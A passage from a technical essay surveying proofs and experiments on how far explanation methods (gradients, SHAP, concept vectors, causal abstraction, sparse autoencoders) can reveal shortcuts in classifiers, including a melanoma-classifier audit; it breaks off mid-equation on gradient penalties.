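People want to use concepts because they make checking a model feasible. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a person if the two reach matching conclusions on every input, once someone has translated between their terms. Even for small pictures of digits, there are too many possible images to check one by one. The paper proves that a shorter check exists only if a smaller set of concepts preserves everything relevant to the task and the translation is *sound*, meaning that the model's term and the person's term apply to the same objects. For two digits, one could then check just 100 combinations. But this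 shortcut depends on the extractor applying "3" to 3s, which the 100 checks do not test.

Bembenek and Murray call the missing property *symbol correctness*, which means that the neural part passes the logical part the true symbols for each input. With the swapping map, every training sum is right even though every symbol is wrong. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which fitting the answers also produces correct symbols for the combinations seen in training. When those conditions fail, someone has to check the extractor against labelled images. This check gives a measured error rate on images like those, and the verifier's proof about "pedestrians" applies to actual people in the road only as reliably as that error rate allows.

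## Proofs about what an explanation leaves open

Even if a model's concepts mean what their names suggest, or the reviewer looks only at pixels and needs no names, the reviewer still has to infer the model's behaviour from an explanation. Very different models may share the same explanation, even when a program computes it without error. Several proofs establish how different those models can be.

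### A shortcut with zero gradient

In the digit example, a network whose output jumped between shades of gray escaped the gradient penalty. The jumps aren't essential, because a smooth function can escape it too. Take a model with two inputs. The input $x_1$ is genuine evidence, equal to 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones. The input $x_2$ is a shortcut that equals 1 for every positive case in the training data and 0 for every negative one. The model computes a score

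$$s=x_1+g(x_2),\qquad g(x_2)=3\big(2(3x_2^2-2x_2^3)-1\big)$$

and gives "positive" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of *g* is $36x_2(1-x_2)$, which is zero at both values that $x_2$ takes.

| Evidence $x_1$ | Shortcut $x_2$ | In training data? | Score | Probability of right answer | Slope on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | yes | −4 | 0.98 | 0 |
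| 1 | 0 | no | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | no | 2 | 0.12 | 0 |

A gradient penalty on $x_2$ is exactly zero on the training data, however heavily the penalty is weighted, and a gradient map gives $x_2$ no importance in any of the four rows. Yet the shortcut $x_2$ moves the score by 6, three times as far as the genuine evidence does, and reversing the shortcut cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.98 to 0.12.

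*Integrated gradients*, a popular alternative, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the example and multiplies the average by the distance. With a baseline of $x_2=0$ and an example in which the shortcut is present, the attribution is

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 36\,t(1-t)\,dt=6,$$

which is exactly how far the shortcut moves the score. For a negative training example, however, $x_2$ is already 0. The distance is zero and so is the attribution, even though reversing the shortcut would again move the score by 6. A reviewer who happened to see only negative examples would find nothing wrong.

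All this proves only that such functions exist. The core of *g*, $3x_2^2-2x_2^3$, is a standard curve for smooth transitions, not one learned in training, and ordinary training might not find anything like it. But Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, got a similar result from training. They fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane and penalised the gradient on the vertical coordinate, which should not have affected the answer. The boundary between the classes was vertical at the training points, as the penalty requires, but curved between them, so the vertical coordinate still affected the answer. A strong additional penalty on large weights, which makes a network smoother, straightened the boundary. They also analysed Gaussian processes, a flexible method of curve fitting, and concluded that zero slope at the training points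 removes the dependence elsewhere only if the fitted functions are very smooth. Their experiment used one toy network, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large networks.

A zero gradient does give a guarantee if the function is smooth enough. Suppose the slope on $x_2$ can change by at most *c* per unit of $x_2$. A function that is flat at 0 and at 1 can reach a slope of at most *c*/2 halfway before it has to level off, so it can rise by at most *c*/4. Moving the score by 6 requires a *c* of at least 24, and for *g* it is 36. If *c* were below 0.4, reversing the shortcut would move the score by less than 0.1. But the gradients at the training points don't provide a limit on *c*, so someone has to establish it separately.

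### How much a correct explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, generalise this dependence on background knowledge. In their setting, a user knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and sees its prediction for one input. They call an explanation of that prediction *informative* if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

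If the class contains all differentiable functions, a gradient is never informative. Given any function and any finite sample, one can change the function in a tiny region around the explained input so that it has the required gradient there, without affecting its value at any sampled point. Every pattern of predictions that was possible before the user saw the gradient is therefore still possible afterwards. The same holds if the class contains only polynomials, with no limit on their degree.

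Their results cover three other kinds of explanation. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature takes its actual value, averaged over all combinations of the other features. An anchor is a simple rule, given with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same answer. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different answer. The table covers ordinary counterfactuals, which need not be the nearest such inputs.

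| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for most inputs | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds without exception | | trees of any depth |
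| Counterfactual | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions that change at a limited rate |

The negative results also cover any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help by itself. The positive results are limited because they count an explanation as informative even if it restricts the model's predictions only in a tiny region around the input. That may not help someone who wants to know what happens when a shortcut is reversed. A real network also has a fixed size, so it can't represent every possible function. How much a gradient rules out for that network depends on how quickly the gradient can change from one input to another, which a reviewer rarely knows.

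### Attributions that add up to the score

Integrated gradients found the shortcut in the positive example because it looked beyond the immediate neighbourhood. Methods of this type have a different weakness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) identified in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions of all the features add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
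- *Linearity*: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then the attribution of a feature depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The task is to infer from an attribution how the output changes when one feature varies within a set distance of its current value. For example, a reviewer may want to know whether the output changes when a watermark gets slightly lighter or darker.

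The theorem needs two conditions. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. This is usually true, since a common baseline is an all-black image or the whole training set. Second, the class of models must be able to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

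The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Completeness and linearity then force the attribution to equal the output at the example minus the average over the baseline. One can draw any behaviour near the example and adjust the function further away until that difference has any desired value. Suppose the feature equals 1, the baseline is 0 and the reviewer cares about values from 0.9 to 1.1. Three models are enough to show the problem:

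- Model A outputs 0 everywhere, so the attribution is 0.
- Model B outputs 0 at the baseline, falls to −1 at 0.9, then climbs steeply through 0 at the example. Its attribution is also 0, although small changes to the feature matter a great deal.
- Model C outputs 0 at the baseline, climbs to 5 at 0.9 and stays there. Its attribution is 5, although small changes to the feature do nothing.

A rule that flags every sensitive model with probability at least 0.9 must also flag some insensitive model with probability at least 0.9.

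This doesn't contradict the attribution of 6 in the shortcut example. The question there was how much the score changes when the shortcut is reset to its baseline value. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, completeness and linearity guarantee that the attribution equals that change. This guarantee doesn't hold when features interact. If the score were $6x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would give each input 3, although resetting either one alone would lower the score by 6.

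Bilodeau and colleagues use a family of very simple models to answer the objection that the theorem covers only the worst case and that nobody trains a network to look like model B. For the curve $ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with baseline values of −0.8 and 0.8 equally likely, the slope is $2a-1$ and the attribution is $0.36a-1$. Their signs disagree when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31 percent of the time if *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for such families between 25 and 50 percent. That range is right for baselines centred on zero, but not for every baseline their statement allows. If the baseline is always 0.8, for example, the signs disagree only 2 percent of the time.

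They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input) did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but were no better than guessing on the three image datasets. The image test was harsh because it treated every pixel as a separate feature, while a person would usually look at a whole region. But the networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failures are not confined to models designed to break an attribution method.

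Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient separates sensitive models from insensitive ones when the changes are small enough. A reviewer therefore needs to know how large a change matters before choosing a method, and can't learn this from a map alone.

Attributions can also change when a developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no method can at once rank all of them, keep the same ranking across retrained models, and agree with what each model uses.

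### Running the model instead

The impossibility theorem applies only to conclusions drawn from the attribution. Someone who can run the model can instead change the feature and look at the output. In the shortcut example, four runs cover every combination of inputs and reveal the shift of 6.

Testing a feature with a continuous range takes more runs, and the tester needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and the tester wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. If it can, the output differs from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, because the feature has to move at least 0.01 for the output to return to that value. Each randomly chosen value therefore has at least a one-in-five chance of exposing the change, and the probability that twelve such values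 all miss it is at most 0.07.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate of over 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can easily do that many, but it can't do the number needed for a thousand pixels.

Outside auditors have a harder job if they can't trust the company that supplies the explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee (2024) considers auditors who pool many predictions and explanations and check them for consistency. If the model has many input features, these auditors may need an extremely large number of queries to detect made-up explanations. *XAudit* (2022) is more encouraging about honest explanations. Its worst-case results are also pessimistic, but in its experiments every type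 of explanation substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers try to identify the algorithm a network runs by looking inside it. One framework for this is *causal abstraction*. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with named intermediate variables and looks for the part of the network that holds each variable. To test a match, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the values in the part thought to hold the variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would under the same swap.

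For example, a sentence might introduce Ann and Bob and end with "Bob gave the keys to", so the next word should be "Ann". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If a researcher copies that variable from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the network's answer should change from "Ann" to "Bob".

A variable rarely sits in a single neuron. Researchers therefore pass a layer's activations through a reversible function, the *alignment map*, swap part of the result and convert it back. Most of them allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets these assumptions:

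1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations completely identify the input, so a complicated enough map can treat each input as a separate case. Under the third, there are always activations that produce the algorithm's answer. Together, these let us construct a map under which every swap has the predicted effect. This works for any algorithm that solves the task, so two incompatible accounts of the same network can both pass the test perfectly.

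Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task at all. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the sentence task. With non-linear maps, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the map itself must have supplied the algorithm. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match at every step. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with its ability.

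The theorem doesn't show that a researcher will find such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set, so testing a map on new kinds of input can expose some spurious matches. On a different task, their non-linear maps never exceeded about 50 percent accuracy for one of the candidate algorithms.

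Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to the argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, nearly any physical system carries out nearly any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to keep the loose definition, since someone who has the map can control the network's answers in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match explains much. People usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map helps only if it picks out parts that the network itself uses. The paper cites work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

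Allowing only linear maps, as this reply might suggest, would not solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that an invertible linear map can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. Their example is an absurd rule in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

An example with two numbers shows how this works. The first, *u*, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, *v*, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so *v* is −1 for each. A reversible linear map describes the same state by $a=u$ and $b=v-u$. The sentence about the man then has $a=-1$ and $b=0$. Copying $a=1$ from the sentence about the woman and leaving *b* unchanged gives $v=a+b=1$, so the verb becomes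 "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map has combined a number that the network doesn't use with one that it does.

The general theorem requires one direction in the network's activations that separates inputs by some property, another direction that changes the output, and inputs that cluster tightly enough. A version with stricter conditions covers maps that are pure rotations, the most common choice. Sutter and colleagues then found a linear map for the gender rule in a real language model, Pythia-1b.

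The match with the gender rule does little harm because nobody would believe the rule. The other case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and one might expect it to store whether the units carry a ten. For 27 + 64, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable. Adding a linear map on just two dimensions produced a match with a strong effect on the answers. But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8 percent, compared with about 99.1 percent when they deleted two random dimensions. They could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as part of addition.

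Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use those dimensions. The match also appeared spurious because the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers tested real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the two directions could line up.

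## Experiments on inspection: finding a flaw the experimenter put there

The theorems about explanations show that inspection can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary networks. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance what a model relies on. Suppose an attribution map for a skin-cancer classifier highlights the healthy skin around a mole. Either the map is wrong or the classifier uses the surrounding skin, and nobody can tell which from the map. A known-answer test removes this ambiguity if the experimenter first confirms that the model uses the planted cue.

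The confirmation matters because a network may not use a shortcut that is present in its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained a sound classifier on dog recordings that all contained a clock. It recognised dogs about equally well with the clock and without it (0.79 and 0.80 on a measure of recall), so it did not rely on the clock. A fair test also needs models without the shortcut, since a method that reported a shortcut in every model would catch every planted one.

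### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts in images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or named dog breeds. In training, each shortcut appeared with only one class, such as children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the linked class. A network counted as using the shortcut if it switched more than 85 percent of the time. A clean network had to switch less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut and class.

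The experimenters tested three kinds of explanation. The first was four types of gradient-based attribution map. The second was concept activation scores, which measure how much a named concept matters to a class. The third was training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for bone age with the hospital tag:

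| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Network that uses the tag against clean network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

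A reviewer who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image will see it highlighted whether or not the network uses it, so the highlighting is poor evidence of reliance. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the clean network matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that used it (0.76 against 0.71).

The last row of the table covers a reviewer who doesn't know about the shortcut and has only untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps look much the same. With the other methods, they are only weakly similar. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. That is plausible, but to establish it from a low similarity score, one would also have to know how much the maps of two clean networks differ. In practice, a reviewer usually has no second network for comparison.

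All the attribution methods did poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when the test was designed to find it. Concept activation scores detected the tag and the stripes when these were among the concepts tested, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but also missed the blur. When only legitimate concepts were tested, the scores did not distinguish a network with a shortcut from a clean one. Training-point ranking had a similar weakness, because the user had to know the shortcut to choose an image that contained it.

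The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them less confident in the classifier, but not enough to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and also saw concept activation scores.

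### Information that a program can use and a person can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which replaced the human reviewer with a program. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, on two collections of computer-drawn shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the program to tell the two kinds apart. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

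With integrated gradients, the program was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one collection and 99 to 100 percent on the other. It was right 68 to 89 percent of the time with rankings of influential training examples, and 57 to 74 percent with extracted concepts. On the easier collection, the program identified the flawed networks at least 98 percent of the time even from maps of images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to classes with no link to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

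They also criticise the similarity scores in the earlier paper. In a toy task, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct map, while a perfect method scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images, so the score must depend heavily on which images one compares and how one prepares them. This makes a value of 0.65 hard to interpret.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues examined what a person who doesn't know the shortcut would notice. Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information the explanations contain for a program that has already learned from 70 networks with the shortcut, and building those networks requires knowing what the shortcut is. Each program was also trained and tested on a single shortcut, so we can't tell from the results whether one trained on squares would detect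 a stripe. But the results do rule out one pessimistic reading of the earlier experiment, that the explanations contain no trace of the flaw.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation scores. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of the paper's tests used as few as 30 pictures of a concept. The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The *concept activation vector*, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and is meant to point from "not striped" to "striped".

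The next step is to check whether a small move along *v* would raise the zebra score. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations of image *x*, and *h* for the rest of the calculation that leads to the zebra score, then

$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of zebra images with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of zebra images}}$$

TCAV stands for testing with concept activation vectors. A score near 1 suggests that stripes count in favour of "zebra", and a score near 0 suggests that they count against it. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep only results that consistently differ from 0.5.

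TCAV can mislead because the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two units. The lighting of a picture adds the same random amount *n* to both units, and stripes add 1 to the first. Striped pictures then have activations (1 + *n*, *n*) and the others have (*n*, *n*). The best linear classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the lighting, so *v* points along (1, −1). Suppose also that the network's score is the value of the second unit. Stripes don't affect the score, but a step along *v* lowers it for every picture. TCAV is therefore 0, which looks like strong evidence that stripes count against the class, and repeating the test with new random pictures would give the same answer each time.

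Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse this problem and propose using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept instead. In the example, this gives (1, 0), which correctly indicates no effect. They also ran known-answer tests, for instance by stamping dates on a few melanoma images so that a network might learn the stamp. They obtained the true direction from pairs of images with and without the stamp. On all three controlled datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was, at every convolutional layer of the network they measured. The classifier's vector was better at separating the two groups, as it had been trained to do.

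That result undermines a check used in many papers, which take a vector to be good if its classifier is accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this check with 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, they trained a classifier, collected pictures without horses that it had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a second classifier to recognise those mistakes. The second classifiers never saw the object itself in training, but on a test that included the real objects they were right 74 percent of the time on average, against 81 percent for the ordinary classifiers and 50 percent for guessing. Most of a classifier's accuracy can evidently come from whatever tends to accompany the object.

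A more recent comparison also looks bad for TCAV, but it is weaker evidence. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) blacked out the image region containing each concept and recorded how much the network's prediction changed. The rank correlation between these changes and TCAV scores was between 0.03 and 0.32 across three networks and two datasets. However, nobody had set in advance how much the networks relied on each concept, and blacking out a region can hide more than the concept, as when covering a smile hides the whole mouth. Their proposed method also works by hiding concepts, so this test favours it. They ran a further experiment to address that objection.

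### An audit of melanoma classifiers and its controls

Tags and stripes are easy to plant, but a hospital would also want to know whether a method can detect reliance on real clinical features. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this for melanoma classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their concepts are the seven items of a checklist that doctors use to assess moles, including an irregular pigment network, visible blood vessels, a blue-white veil and "regression structures" (areas where the lesion has faded).

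The researchers use a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. It takes seven numbers, one for each item on the checklist. They raise one number from 0 to 1 while keeping the starting noise and the other six numbers fixed. This produces a series of pictures that should show the same mole with more and more of one feature. They feed the series to a classifier and record the change in its *logit*, the logarithm of the odds it gives to melanoma. Unlike a regression on existing photographs, this method changes the feature directly.

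The method depends on each knob changing the concept it is meant to change. A second concept model, trained separately on expert labels, measured the concepts in the generated pictures. The matching knob raised a concept's reading more than any other knob did for only four of the seven concepts: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures. Even these four knobs had side effects. For example, the pigmentation knob raised the reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the reading for blue-white veil by 7.2. A classifier therefore responds to everything the knob changes, not only to the intended concept.

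Rahman and colleagues wrote each pass-or-fail rule into their code before the run that tested it. The first rule applied to two control classifiers, one trained to detect pigmentation and the other to detect the blue-white veil. For each, turning the matching knob had to produce the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of four starting points. They also trained a negative control on shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest response had to stay below a quarter of the typical figure for the real melanoma classifiers.

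The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed from all four starting points, so the audit was invalid by its own rule. The failure came from the veil control itself. Almost no images in the collection have a clear veil (41 of 33,126 reached half of the scale), so the "high veil" and "low veil" training groups hardly differed in veil and differed far more in blood vessels and pigment network. The control had probably learned those features instead, and the knobs for blood vessels and pigmentation moved it about four times as far as the veil knob did. TCAV passed the veil control, but only because its example pictures came from the same confounded labels.

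In the next round, the researchers paired each image that scored high on a concept with one that scored low on it but had similar scores on the other six concepts and the same melanoma label. They trained four control classifiers for each of the four usable knobs. The concept labels came from the same model that had supplied the numbers for training the generator, so a shared error could make a knob and a control agree. The researchers therefore built more controls with labels from the second concept model.

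| Method | Controls passed, first labeller | Controls passed, second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, researchers' own version | 11 of 16 | not run |
| TCAV, from the software library Captum | 0 of 3 | not run |
| Regression on concept scores of real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12, but circular |

The second labeller yielded too few pairs to test regression structures, so there are 12 controls instead of 16. These counts make the result look stronger than it is, because the four controls for each concept share the same training pairs. The study supports the result for three concepts under both sets of labels and for regression structures under only one. The two labellers also learned from the same expert-labelled images.

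The low score for TCAV may not apply to every version of it. The researchers point out that in the last layers of some networks the gradient is the same for every image, which forces each TCAV score to be 0 or 1. This does not explain four of the five failures, which were on a vision transformer. The researchers did not try the difference-of-averages vector, which might do better.

### What networks trained on shuffled labels do

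The first negative control had passed easily, with a response only 2 percent as large as the typical melanoma classifier's, but this result was also misleading. The control's outputs hardly varied from image to image, so all its responses were small. After the researchers divided each classifier's responses by the usual spread of its outputs, the control's response was 47 percent as large as the typical melanoma classifier's, well over the limit of 25 percent.

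They then trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels. These networks can't have learned anything about melanoma, but they showed a positive and significant response to a knob in 13 percent of tests. Eleven of the 18 networks responded most strongly to pigmentation. Four would have passed as pigmentation detectors under the rule for controls.

The outputs do change, because all the networks started from general visual features learned on everyday photographs, and a change as visible as a darker mole will shift the output of almost any function of those features. The significance test checked whether one particular network responds consistently across generated images, but it could not show whether melanoma training was the reason. Without a comparison against networks trained on shuffled labels, an auditor can therefore mistake an ordinary sensitivity to images for something the model learned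 from its task. A developer can train a few dozen such networks fairly easily, but an outside auditor without the data and the training recipe can't.

The pigmentation finding remained after the comparison with the shuffled-label networks. Relative to the spread of outputs, the average effect was about four times as large in the six original classifiers as in those networks. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on a second dataset, by 4.01. A rise of 3.12 would take a classifier's estimate that a mole is melanoma from 10 percent to about 72 percent. The effect of regression structures looked reliable on the main dataset but appeared consistently in only one of the six classifiers trained on the second.

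This doesn't show that the classifiers are flawed. Doctors use pigmentation too, though the checklist counts irregular blotches as a minor sign. No dermatologist judged whether the generated pictures show the abnormal forms that matter, and the pictures are only 128 pixels wide. Turning the pigmentation knob also changed the overall colour, which seems to account for part of the effect.

### What passing a control is worth

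Regression on concept scores and the audit both passed every matched control, but they contradicted each other on the real melanoma classifiers. According to the regression, blood vessels mattered most in all six original classifiers, and regression structures counted against melanoma. In the audit, the blood-vessel knob had little effect on average, and the knob for regression structures strongly raised the score.

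The regression method goes wrong when concepts are correlated, as they are in the data that trained the melanoma classifiers. The matched controls could not expose this weakness because pairing the images had removed most of the correlation. A later analysis suggested that the classifiers do respond to blood vessels, but that the audit missed part of the response because its knob also reduces other suspicious features. So a method can pass a test on a concept in one model and still mislead about that concept in another.

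Passing gives some reason to trust the audit on pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation, in classifiers similar to the controls. It gives little reason to trust the audit on regression structures, because the controls for that concept responded to another knob about as strongly as to their own. The other three items on the checklist have no adequate knob. Surgical ink isn't on the checklist, so a classifier could rely on it without the audit showing any sign of this. Earlier researchers found that ink raises the melanoma scores of a certified network.

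### Looking for flaws that nobody has named

Some methods try to find the relevant concepts themselves. *Sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use mainly on language models, rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a good result. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The directions they found were almost all common ones, which suggests that the method could miss a shortcut that occurs in few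 inputs.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. This comparison serves the same purpose as the shuffled labels. The partly random versions scored almost as well on how interpretable their directions seemed (0.87 against 0.90) and just as well on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the known-answer test to the benchmarks, using deliberately damaged autoencoders and one that is perfect by construction.

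Methods that work from a model's behaviour have had more encouraging results. In the audio experiments, Bolaños and colleagues silenced short stretches of each recording to find which ones mattered to the classifier. Six audio-language models described those stretches, and a language model condensed the descriptions into a few recurring concepts. Nobody told the system what to look for. It identified the shortcut in three of the four classifiers that had learned one: laughter in the applause classifier, male speech in the car classifier and speech in the running-water classifier. For the bird classifier, whose shortcut was wind, it produced only "continuous sound".

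A person would still have to decide which of the listed concepts is a flaw. The clean applause classifier's list included "beep" and "explosion" as well as applause. The researchers attribute the beeps to music that the silencing had cut off, and the explosions to models misdescribing the applause. They counted a clean classifier as a success if the right concept appeared on its list, whatever else the list contained, so the perfect score on clean classifiers does not measure false alarms.

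*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method that looks for predictions that depend unusually heavily on either the picture or the text, without naming concepts. The experimenters planted shortcuts in classifiers that use both. The method flagged every case tested in which the shortcut was in the picture and 73.8 percent of those in which it was in the text. It raised no false alarms, but each test group had only 10 to 15 inputs before filtering. Because the method looks for departures from a model's usual behaviour, it might well miss a shortcut that the model usually relies on.

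In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues used an AI agent to find which visual attributes a model relies on. The agent forms hypotheses and tests them by generating and editing images. If its description of the model fails to predict the model's scores for new images, it starts another round. The researchers tested the agent on 130 image recognisers they had built with a known dependence, such as one that gives birds a lower score unless they are on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the recognisers' behaviour better than those of earlier systems, and almost as well as the correct descriptions.

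Ten further recognisers had two dependences each. In five of them both conditions had to hold, as with a bench detector that gives high scores only to wooden benches on a beach, and the agent identified both conditions in four. In the other five either condition was enough, and the agent identified both in only one. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a current one might be more thorough. But the problem is also partly hard in itself, because if either wood or a beach is enough, a description that mentions only wood will predict the scores well unless the test images include a metal bench on a beach. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stopped once it had found one condition. Someone who then trained away the detector's dependence on wood would leave its dependence on beaches in place.

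## Experiments on revision: correcting a model through its explanations

Researchers who find a shortcut in a model still have to remove it. They usually train the model until its explanations look right, hoping that its behaviour will improve too. In experiments, the explanations usually improve, but the behaviour does so much less reliably.

### Penalties, rewards and counterexamples

With the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, training as a whole minimises

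$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\,\big\|m_n\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x_n)\big\|_2^2\Big]+\beta\,\|\theta\|_2^2$$

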